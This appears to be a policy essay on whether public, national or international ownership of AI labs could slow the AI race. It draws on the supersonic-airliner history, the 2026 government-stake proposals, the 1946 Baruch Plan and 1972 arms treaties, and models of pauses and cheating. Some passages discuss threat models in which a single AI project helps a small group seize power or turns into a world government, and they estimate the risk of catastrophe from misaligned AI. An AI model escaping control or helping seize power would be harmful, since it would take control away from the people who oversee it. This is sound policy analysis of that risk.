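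Private investors did not replace the government's money. The programme's director had doubted that they would, as The Press' *S.S.T. PROJECT LIKELY TO DIE AFTER SENATE VOTE* (1971) reports. According to HistoryLink, the cancellation led to 7,500 layoffs while Boeing was already losing other work.

The disaster that Halaby had predicted for American aviation did not follow. The American airlines Pan American and TWA gave up their Concorde options in January 1973, and Concorde's market outside Britain and France collapsed. American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde Jet* (2026) argues that failing to build a rival saved the United States from a commercial disaster. The American withdrawal may even have hurt Concorde's sales, because airlines that had reserved aircraft for fear of falling behind now had one less supersonic competitor to worry about.

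### What made it possible to leave

The United States could leave the race mainly because losing did not threaten its survival. If Concorde had succeeded, American companies would have lost sales and jobs, but American airlines could have bought it. Horwitch describes national defence as a "shield" that had protected earlier projects, such as the first atomic bomb, from their critics. Supporters of the supersonic airliner could appeal only to prestige and foreign competition, and by 1971 these arguments were not enough.

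Officials also believed they could catch up later. Black and Osborne's estimate that a delay of two or three years would do little harm made it easier to resist a crash programme. A government that expects a few months' lead in AI to be decisive would find such advice much harder to accept.

Opponents of the American supersonic airliner had regular chances to stop it, because Congress had to keep approving money for it. The work ended when Congress refused. Britain and France committed to the whole of Concorde at once, and in 1973 a British parliamentary committee criticised them for not setting points at which they could withdraw. Congress could not stop the AI race in the same way, because private investors pay for most frontier AI development in the United States.

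Open debate helped American opponents publicise the costs and environmental risks, but it did not lead Britain to cancel Concorde, even though members of parliament asked more than a thousand questions about the aircraft. Public opinion could also favour carrying on. Peter Jay, a former Treasury official, remembered newspapers attacking "wicked bureaucrats" whenever the cabinet considered cancelling an impressive British technology. Jenkins thought that trade unions and the press were the best allies Concorde's makers had against the government.

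The Soviet Union had no public budget fight or independent legislature, and it took longer to give up. After passenger flights ended in 1978, the state airline used the Tu-144 for freight, and the factory kept building it until 1983. By then there was little prestige left to win, since Concorde had been carrying passengers across the Atlantic for seven years.

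## What public ownership would change in the AI race

Congress could stop the American supersonic airliner because it was paying for the project. Public ownership might give a government similar power over AI, but only in some forms. A government with a few percent of a lab's shares has little say over how fast the lab works, but one that runs the country's only frontier lab chooses the pace itself.

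### The stake proposals of summer 2026

The idea of a government stake came from the industry. Altman first put it to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and in April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported that by June senior officials were considering shares in the largest developers. On June 5 Trump told reporters that a stake would almost be "a partnership with the American public", according to Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* (2026). The same week Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, called for a far larger stake.

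| Who | Size of the stake | Where the shares would go |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 percent | A fund or accounts for American households |
| Scott Bessent, treasury secretary | Not stated | "Trump Accounts", which are investment accounts for children |
| Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | Not stated | A sovereign wealth fund |
| Bernie Sanders | 50 percent | A fund run by an independent commission |

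The administration had not decided when Semafor described the two secretaries' plans in June, and executives at Microsoft and Meta had reacted coldly. In July, a person familiar with OpenAI's offer called the talks very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The government acquired its 9.9 percent stake in Intel under the CHIPS Act, but a deal with the AI labs would probably need a new act of Congress.

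Sanders introduced his bill on June 18 with no cosponsors (Fortune, 2026), and Roll Call (2026) called it unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists its referral to the Senate Finance Committee, also on June 18, as the last action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Most of these proposals had little to do with slowing the race. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes the president's interest as a dealmaker's search for profit. NetChoice, a technology lobby group that opposes the stakes, notes that supporters also present them as a way to outcompete America's adversaries. The exception is Sen. Bernie Sanders, who said in a statement from his office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that the American people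 must be able to "slow it down".

### Why shares in rival labs might not slow them

Suppose a government owns 5 percent of each of two labs competing for a market worth $100 billion. It receives $5 billion whichever lab wins, so as an investor it has no reason to want them to race each other. But each lab's managers answer to the owners of the other 95 percent, who still want their lab to win. Some private investors already hold shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two companies still compete fiercely.

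If the government owned a small stake in American AI companies, it would gain when they became more valuable as a group and lose when Chinese developers took their customers. The stake would therefore leave the rivalry among those companies unchanged, but give the government a new financial reason to care about foreign competition.

Public ownership could also make the government a less independent regulator. In summer 2026 the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models, and news of the stake talks came days after Washington had delayed GPT-5.6. Axios noted that a shareholding would give the government a vested interest in such decisions. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI later sought, a 5 percent stake would be worth $70 billion. If delaying a model cut the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose $7 billion on paper. That is little compared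 with the federal budget, so the money alone would seldom determine whether the government delayed a model.

Politics could make the stake matter more than its size suggests. Trump said he "should be a stockbroker" when discussing the Intel deal, and Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent by July. A president who takes credit for a rising share price may not want to approve a delay that lowers it. Trump's administration had already tied security decisions to revenue when it granted AMD and Nvidia export licences for China in return for 15 percent of their sales there.

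A shareholder with special rights can do more. The administration used its "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives it a say over certain decisions, to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The same kind of share in an AI lab could in principle let officials block a dangerous training run. But in the steel case, politicians used their influence to keep production going, which is closer to what the minority of the Nye Committee feared from government arms factories.

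### What half the shares would do

Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would give the public much more influence over AI companies. It would require those with annual sales above $200 million to issue enough new shares for the government to hold half of every class. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and name as many directors as those shares allowed. Shareholders could not sue the directors for putting public safety ahead of profit.

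With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass its own. Its veto might be enough to stop a reckless launch if the decision reached the board, but managers make many choices about training and testing without asking the board.

One clause in the bill could prevent the commission from slowing all the labs at once. It forbids the commission to use its votes at competing companies to coordinate their "competitive conduct," or in any way that has that effect. If the commission voted for the same six-month pause at every lab, a company could argue that the commission had broken the law. The commission could answer that a safety pause is different from fixing prices. The bill's goals include public safety, which would support that answer, but they also include "fair competition."

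The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* raises the opposite concern, that directors with the same instructions will tend to vote the same way at every company. The think tank doubts that anyone could enforce the ban on coordination, and it expects the result to be weaker competition and slower innovation. For anyone who fears a race, that is the best argument for the bill. If the American Action Forum is right, the fund would achieve some of what Gan's common rule does, despite the ban.

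Other parts of the bill would keep up the pressure to develop AI quickly. The government could pay out 5 percent of the fund's value each year, and Sanders's office estimates that these payments would start at more than $1,000 per person. If a speed limit reduced the companies' value by a fifth, each payment would eventually fall by about $200, which voters would notice, though they might accept it.

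The bill would also separate AI businesses from companies that do other things. Google's AI lab can currently rely on advertising revenue, but as an independent company it would have to satisfy AI customers and investors, as OpenAI does. Because the bill bars the fund from rescuing a failing AI company, managers would still fear bankruptcy.

### Nationalising the labs

A government could also buy the labs outright and leave them as separate organisations. This would remove the pressure from investors, since a fully state-owned lab has no share price to support. Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders think market pressure is strong enough to override good intentions. The founders of OpenAI, and later of Anthropic, feared what companies such as Google would do with AI and promised their labs would be different. In Schneier and Sanders's account, market pressure then led both labs to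 behave in the ways they had been founded to avoid.

The labs could remain rivals without shareholders. Los Alamos and Livermore competed for assignments although the government owned both, and the directors of a state-owned OpenAI and Anthropic would have similar reasons to hurry. The government could set one pace for both companies, but owning them would not make it do so.

Schneier and Sanders want the government to step in if investors abandon the two companies. Without those investors, the labs could afford fewer chips, and this part of the American race would slow down unless the government intervened. Nationalisation would keep the work going with public money. Schneier and Sanders may have good reasons to want that, such as keeping the technology in public hands, but nationalisation would probably make AI advance faster than if the government let the companies shrink.

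Other supporters of nationalisation, such as Ackerman, start from the danger of AI. Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former economist at the International Monetary Fund, compare AI with nuclear technology, which can supply power or destroy cities. Their case, as Khanna (2026) summarises it in *Who should own AI?*, rests on the fact that states everywhere control nuclear technology under international treaties.

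The comparison with nuclear weapons supports government control of who may use AI well. It does little to support the hope that public ownership would calm the race, because states owned their nuclear weapons programmes and raced anyway. The nuclear precedent for limiting a race is the treaties, which a government can't get by buying companies.

Khanna replies that a government can guard uranium but can't control code already downloaded onto millions of laptops. This is true of existing models, including the free Chinese ones, but it matters less for the race, which is about models that nobody has trained yet. Training those takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. Khanna accepts that the case for nationalisation is strongest for the most capable models, and much weaker for chip factories and start-ups.

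He also expects nationalised labs to produce AI that may be safer but would very likely arrive later and be less capable. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly predicts that officials would protect established companies and choose technologies for political reasons, causing the United States to lose ground in the global race. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

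If these critics are right that nationalisation would slow AI development, it would also reduce the pressure created by rivalry between companies, as its supporters want. The two sides would then disagree about what China would do in the meantime. Thierer thinks the United States can't risk being slower, while a supporter could answer that a lead of several months lets it slow down somewhat.

But the critics may be wrong that public ownership would slow AI development. Thierer's main examples are American airlines and broadcasting, where regulators protected companies from competition and no foreign rival threatened the country. Apollo and the Soviet missile programmes show that governments can develop technology very fast when they are afraid of losing. A nationalised lab would probably move much faster if officials treated it as a weapon than if they treated it as a utility.

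Some opponents care more about political power than about the race. Michael Bloomberg, founder of the financial data company, said Trump's ownership plan would make George Orwell "blush" (Roytburg (2026), *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan would make ‘George Orwell blush’*). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against nationalisation and called Sanders's proposal a "stupidity tax" (Ma (2026), *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Sacks has also said that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of companies and government that is already under way. If he is right, foreign governments would have more reason to treat American labs as part of the state.

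### One American project

A single national project would do the most to end rivalry at home. In the example of five companies and two state projects, having fewer rivals reduced the danger unless hostility rose enough to cancel the gain. Forethought examines in more detail how hostility might rise that much.

First, no other American lab could win the race. Teams within the project might still compete for chips and credit, but one director could stop them. The country would also lose the benefits of competition. Rival labs examine each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and have experts who can recognise a competitor's mistakes. If the project absorbed all of these experts, fewer people outside it could notice that something was wrong.

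The second effect concerns the lead over China. The project could combine the chips of several companies, reach each stage sooner, and then use the extra time for caution. Here is an example with invented numbers, in months until each country builds the same dangerous kind of AI if it never pauses:

| | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing American labs | 24 | 32 | 8 |
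| One project, no Chinese response | 18 | 32 | 14 |
| One project, China saves a tenth of its time | 18 | 29 | 11 |
| One project, China saves a quarter of its time | 18 | 24 | 6 |

In the last row, both countries save a quarter of their time, but the American lead shrinks from eight months to six because the same percentage takes more months off China's longer timeline. China has to save only six months to cancel the American benefit from centralising, so it doesn't have to gain more from centralising than the United States does.

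Even then, the project might have more time for caution than a private lab has now. A leading private lab that pauses loses its place to the next American lab, which Amodei estimates is only a few months behind. The project would have no domestic rival, so it could use the whole six months. Removing domestic competitors would create this advantage even if pooling chips saved no time.

Forethought mentions several things that could make the lead shorter than in the table, including bureaucracy, fewer competing ideas, and Chinese attempts to hold the project back, such as a blockade of Taiwan, where most of the best AI chips are made. Theft could erase the lead. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better help from the intelligence agencies, but it would also be a more tempting target, and Forethought can't tell which effect would be larger.

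The hardest problem may be getting the project to use its lead to pause. Politicians who had created it to beat China would have to explain why it was standing still while China caught up. The project's staff, and members of Congress with data centres in their districts, would have their own reasons to continue. France nationalised its arms makers in 1936 but still rearmed because of Germany.

A publicly owned AI project could still pause. NASA stopped flying astronauts for more than 20 months, but only after the Apollo 1 fire killed three of them. Congress could also refuse the project its annual funding, but it would lose most of that power if the project could fund itself by selling AI.

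### Forethought's verdict and the objections to it

Forethought's best guess is that centralising AI development would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project closely tied to the president could help a small group seize control of the country, and no other lab would have comparable AI to resist it. Forethought is less certain how centralising would affect racing, because China might lack the chips to respond and regulation might fail to restrain competing American labs.

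Whether the project is worthwhile depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI. Forethought puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at less than 10 percent. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher should worry less about who controls AI and more about whether anyone does. For that person, even a modest reduction in racing could justify the project.

Forethought also pays little attention to the fact that each separate project is another chance to build a disastrous AI, even if nobody hurries. If five labs each had an independent 5 percent chance of building one, the overall risk would be about 23 percent. A single project would have to be more than four times as dangerous as each of those labs to match that risk. The real difference is probably smaller, because labs use similar methods and would tend to make the same mistakes.

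Another objection is that, if pooling chips speeds up the work, a national project would reach dangerous capabilities earlier than private labs would. It may have better security than the labs on any given date, but it would also need that security sooner, and researchers would have had less time to learn how to control such models. A fair comparison would look at how well prepared each arrangement is at the same level of capability.

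The quality of the people in charge could matter more than any of this. A president might choose a director for loyalty, and if there were only one project, no other lab could do better. Forethought partly agrees. It thinks that whether a national project is good or bad matters more than whether there is one project or several.

### Ownership compared with regulation

A law that limits the speed of every American lab could remove much of the domestic race without changing who owns them. In Gan's model, a common rule has the same effect whoever owns the labs. Forethought suggests requiring a central body's approval before anyone trains a significantly more capable model.

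| | A speed limit on private labs | A single national project |
|---|---|---|
| Competition at home | Continues within the limit | Ends, except between teams |
| New private labs | The same law covers them | The government needs a separate law to stop them |
| Computing power | Stays divided | One organisation can pool it |
| Who judges whether a model is safe enough | A regulator without a lab of its own | The government that built the model, unless it sets up an independent judge |
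| Likely Chinese reaction | Probably milder | Possibly a competing project |

Recent events suggest that the American government doesn't need to own a lab to restrict it. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos model and on Fable, a version open to the public, and later that month it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It had no shares in either company. But these measures affected the release of finished models, and limiting what a lab trains in private would be harder.

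Public ownership would help most where a rule is hard to enforce. A private lab under a speed limit still wants to win, so it has a reason to work up to the limit, look for research that the law doesn't count, and hide what it finds. A government that owned the lab could appoint managers with less to gain from doing this. But a law can also put inspectors inside a private lab, which is close to what Amodei has offered voluntarily. And state ownership didn't stop the Soviet design bureaus from misleading the government about what their weapons could do.

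An owner can also give orders that are difficult to write into law. A regulator can forbid a training run, but it can't easily make a company's best researchers work on safety and do it well. The owner of a national project can move people and chips from training to safety work within days. It can also combine several companies' chips to lengthen the lead over China, which a legal limit on the speed of AI development can't do.

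One disadvantage is that the government would be judging its own work. An official who delays a private lab's model disappoints a company, but an official who delayed a national project's model would be holding up the president's own programme.

Public ownership also can't make a government want to slow down. Trump is already reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to keep America's lead, and he would have the same reason not to slow labs that the government owned.

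## International ownership and verified agreements

Public ownership within one country leaves the rivalry between states in place. Governments could reduce that rivalry by owning the dangerous work jointly, much as Kautsky imagined a cartel of great powers, or by keeping separate programmes and agreeing on limits that each side can check. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed the first approach for nuclear weapons in 1946 and adopted the second in 1972.

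### Why inspectors were not enough in 1946

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior US State Department official, asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the publicly owned Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group. The other members were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and executives from a telephone company, Monsanto and General Electric. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explain that they first tried to design a system of inspection and unanimously concluded that it would fail.

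Under such a system, each country would run its own nuclear industry and promise not to build bombs. But most of the work needed for a power station is also needed for a bomb. A reactor that generates power can also make plutonium, so inspectors would have to work out what a country meant to do with material it was allowed to have. The report gives an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single plant of one type. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, probably including students. They would also fall behind technically, and they could not search intelligently for a factory that used a method they had never heard of.

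The consultants thought the political problem was worse, and called national rivalry "the heart of the difficulty". If every country had a programme it could turn to making bombs, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give each a reason to cheat first.

They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. International ownership would make cheating much easier to recognise. Inspectors would not have to prove what a uranium mine was for, because anyone but the authority who opened one would be breaking the rules. The authority's staff would also do the most advanced research, so they would know what to look for.

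The authority could not have defended a plant against the country it stood in. The report therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, other governments would have similar ones on theirs.

This plan went further than nationalisation because it took the dangerous work away from governments as well as companies. But some of its technical assumptions were wrong. It relied partly on "denaturing" bomb material so that it would be useful only for peaceful purposes. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that this is not really possible.

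### How the Baruch Plan changed the proposal

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and made several changes to it. In his speech on June 14, 1946 (reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946)), he proposed giving the authority "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, so it might run some without owning them. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he also wanted to leave mining and refining to private industry.

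Baruch insisted that no country should be able to use its UN Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. He argued that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. Critics replied that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war.

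The order of the steps was a bigger obstacle. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working, while the Soviet Union would have to accept a survey of its uranium near the start. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium supplies, and that the plan required them to show both immediately. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and then destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

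In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. OSTI's *international control*, part of a US government history, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

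Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials were unenthusiastic too. They wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe while their own army was shrinking, and they expected to keep their monopoly for years. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have helped, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed so much that Stalin would have seen it as a threat to the Soviet Union's survival.

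The Baruch Plan's failure suggests that an international owner is hard to create while one country is ahead, since the United States did not want to disarm first and the Soviet Union did not want to open up to inspection first. It is weak evidence about whether such an owner would work, because no government ever tried one.

### What the 1972 agreements limited

In May 1972 President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow that left both countries' weapons programmes in place. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. The five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers on land and limited the number on submarines. The United States had 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600.

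Each country used its own satellites and other "national technical means" to watch the other, so neither had to admit inspectors. Both promised not to interfere with this monitoring. It avoided the main problem of 1946, because satellites could count missile silos without anyone having to open a laboratory. The two sides were also much closer to equal than in 1946. Each could survive an attack and strike back, so a few dozen hidden missiles would not have won a war.

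But the Interim Agreement froze only what could be counted by satellite, and satellite images don't show how many warheads a missile carries. The buildup of warheads sped up. Over the next decade, both countries fitted more of their missiles with several warheads and added thousands of warheads.

An agreement on AI could run into the same difficulty. Large data centres are easy to find, like silos, but better training methods are as hard to see as extra warheads. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the lowest rate, a model that takes 90,000 chips to train today would take only 10,000 in two years, which would be easier to hide. Barnett therefore thinks a lasting agreement would have to restrict some research as well as large training runs.

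Zaidi and Dafoe mention another difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Once a country can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, more weapons add little to its security, but nobody has identified a level of ability beyond which better AI would stop being an advantage. A violation too small to matter in a nuclear arms agreement in 1972 might therefore matter a great deal in an agreement on AI.

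### Forethought's Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* returns to the idea of shared ownership, using Intelsat as its model. The United States and other countries created this organisation in 1964 to own and run communications satellites together. Its members voted in proportion to their investment, and their first agreement was temporary.

The AGI project would have nine founders. These are the United States, its intelligence partners Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries with an essential part in making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would agree not to train other models above a certain size without its approval. With a monopoly, it could afford to stop for a few months at a dangerous point. The draft treaty divides the shares like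 this:

| Who holds the shares | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries that keep to the rules | 10% |
| Later members and private investors | 23% |

Countries vote in proportion to their shares, and private investors have no votes. The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, need two-thirds of the vote. The United States could block any major decision, and the founders together have 67 percent, just enough to pass one. Forethought's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision, but its draft treaty omits this safeguard. Without it, the United States could bypass the other founders by winning over enough non-founding countries.

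The United States would gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips by joining. Its partners could also pressure it. The Netherlands, for instance, could threaten to withhold the machines that print the most advanced chips. The other founders would join mainly because they might otherwise have no say over AGI. Forethought admits that many of the threats it lists look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe superintelligence is near.

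The draft treaty invites China to join later. If China stayed out but did not train forbidden models or attack members, it would still receive some profits, access to some models, and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty. The treaty sets aside 10 percent of profits for rule-abiding countries, half divided equally among them and half by population. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so it would get a little under 1 percent of the profits. Sharing the prize lowers enmity in the precipice model, but such a small share would hardly change China's choice. The promise about sovereignty would matter more than the money, if China could believe it. Otherwise, the project would end the rivalry among its members but leave China facing a stronger coalition.

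### A project that might become a world government

If AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, its owner might become more powerful than every existing state. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first successful project could turn into a world government without anyone planning it. A private company is the least likely to become one, because its own government could monitor it and take it over, whereas a national project has no such authority above it.

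Sharing control among several democracies makes a dictatorship less likely, because if one government turns authoritarian, the others can resist it. But a coalition that included most of the strongest countries would leave fewer outsiders able to stop it. To keep members in check, Forethought's plan would place half the computing power outside the United States and give every founding member access to switches that could disable the data centres, as well as part of the encrypted model. Members would also have to renegotiate the arrangement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner.

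Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse to give foreign leaders such switches. The renegotiation is also a weak protection, because a country that had gained control of a superintelligence by then would not need to bargain. The project would put half its computing power in one country, whereas Barnard and colleagues wanted in 1946 to spread plants so evenly that seizing them would give no country an advantage. Forethought supports its plan only tentatively and has become more hesitant since writing it, partly because it now thinks companies may have enough commercial reason to make AI safe.

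### What a foreign rival adds to Gan's model

Gan's model of three competing labs had no foreign rival. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a second country that starts six months behind. If only the leading country adopted the common rule from the earlier model, the follower would overtake it after about 14 months. Gan therefore looks for the best steady pace that keeps the leader ahead, and compares it with pauses:

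| What the two countries do | Risk of catastrophe from either |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| The leader slows to the best steady pace, the follower races | 57% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months, the follower races | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2% |

The pauses look especially good partly because countries that pause also move computing power into safety research. An agreement adds very little to a 12-month pause, since the leader could achieve almost as much by pausing alone. It mainly helps by allowing a longer pause, because a leader that paused alone would lose its lead after 12 months.

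All these figures rest on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the transition to AI that surpasses human scientists. If the other country's work remains dangerous until it completes the transition too, even a 24-month joint pause leaves a risk of 79 percent.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The follower needs 12 months to make up six because it learns much of what it knows from the leader. When the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, and the follower has to rely on its own slower research. In the simplest version of the model, the time it needs is

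ln(1 + u)/δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is how much faster the follower initially advances by copying than by its own research. If δ is 0.132 and u is 3.9, the follower needs about 12 months.

Gan took the six-month lag and the 12 months from the AI Futures Project and calculated how much copying would make them consistent. He did not measure these numbers himself. In his full model, copying has to provide 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. American officials who blame distillation for China's gains would find that plausible. If Chinese labs rely more on their own research than that, they would catch up sooner.

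### Why time runs out on a pause

When both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but each keeps adding chips. A country that cheats later in the pause therefore has more computing power to cheat with, and its rival has less time to find out and respond.

To find out when cheating pays, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for a joint pause, 1 for a race, and 3.2 for a secret advance that succeeds. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts and both are back in a race. If p is the chance of catching it in time, cheating is worth

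1 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p),

which equals 2.5 when p is about 0.32. A one-in-three chance of detection is therefore enough to make cheating unprofitable, although a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

As the time to respond gets shorter, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance of detection, which costs more:

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up secretly | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
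|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

In the model, a race has a payoff of 1, so both countries are willing to pay for monitoring until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, they cooperate until at least month 31.8. The model stops applying then because the pause ends at month 36, and a follower that started cheating after that point could not catch up before the leader restarted. If monitoring costs twice as much, they can't reach an agreement. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, which would need cheaper monitoring or some other way to make cooperation last longer.

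One way is to stop adding chips. Barnett notes that a handful of factories make nearly all the most advanced ones, so they could have the same role as uranium mines in the 1946 report. Limiting new chips would cost more than pausing research because it would also limit the AI services that companies can sell. Gan considers a cheaper addition, in which the follower agrees to do as much safety research as the leader. This makes the pause more valuable to both and extends cooperation to month 25.5.

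The dates are only illustrative. Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and to control over AI, and he also chose the cost of monitoring himself. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a violation, cooperation ends at month 10.9. When he replaces the assumed risks in the payoffs with those from his own scenario, an agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart, so its threat to restart isn't believable. If he also lowers the danger of full-speed development from 75 to 25 percent, the countries have so little to gain from a pause that cooperation ends almost immediately.

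The model also treats being overtaken temporarily as a serious defeat, although in Gan's main example a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still reach the final stage first. The general point that a visible lead can stay the same while the time to respond to cheating shrinks seems more reliable. Even a workable agreement leaves a trust dilemma, since each country would still race if it expected the other to.

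### Whether state projects are easier to inspect

One state-owned project per country looks easier to check than several companies. Inspectors would have fewer organisations to inspect. A government could order the work to stop, and it could not blame a violation on a company that had disobeyed it. If each country allowed only one project, any large training run outside those projects would be an obvious warning sign, as an unauthorised uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plan.

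Secrecy could cancel these advantages. Barnett warns that states may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres or classified research programmes. Even if a state had nothing to hide, the other side couldn't confirm it. Private labs find it harder to hide their work because they have customers, investors and staff who can leave for a competitor. Fairly few people can advance frontier AI, so outsiders might also notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme. Outsiders wouldn't have that clue if these researchers already worked on a classified national project, because they would already be silent about their work.

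A secret project would make monitoring more expensive, and in Gan's model doubling that cost rules out an agreement. Centralising could also lengthen or shorten the time available to respond. If a closed American project halved what China learns by copying, China would need about 15 months to catch up instead of 12. But if China started its own project in response and relied more on its own research, the time would shrink. When Gan roughly doubles the speed of the follower's own research and reduces its copying to match, the last date for cooperation falls from month 18.9 to month 8.

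State ownership does not have to prevent inspection. The American and Soviet governments owned their nuclear forces and distrusted each other deeply, yet both accepted inspectors at sensitive military sites under the 1991 START treaty. By then they had nearly twenty years of experience with the simpler arms limits agreed in 1972. The US–China channel for AI incidents does not let either country check what the other is building.

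Secrecy probably matters more than who owns the lab, because a private company doing classified work in military data centres can be as hard to inspect as a government project. A civilian national project that admitted foreign inspectors from the start could be easier to verify than today's companies. A project modelled on the Manhattan Project would almost certainly be harder to verify, and its government would struggle to admit inspectors later without revealing what it had already done.
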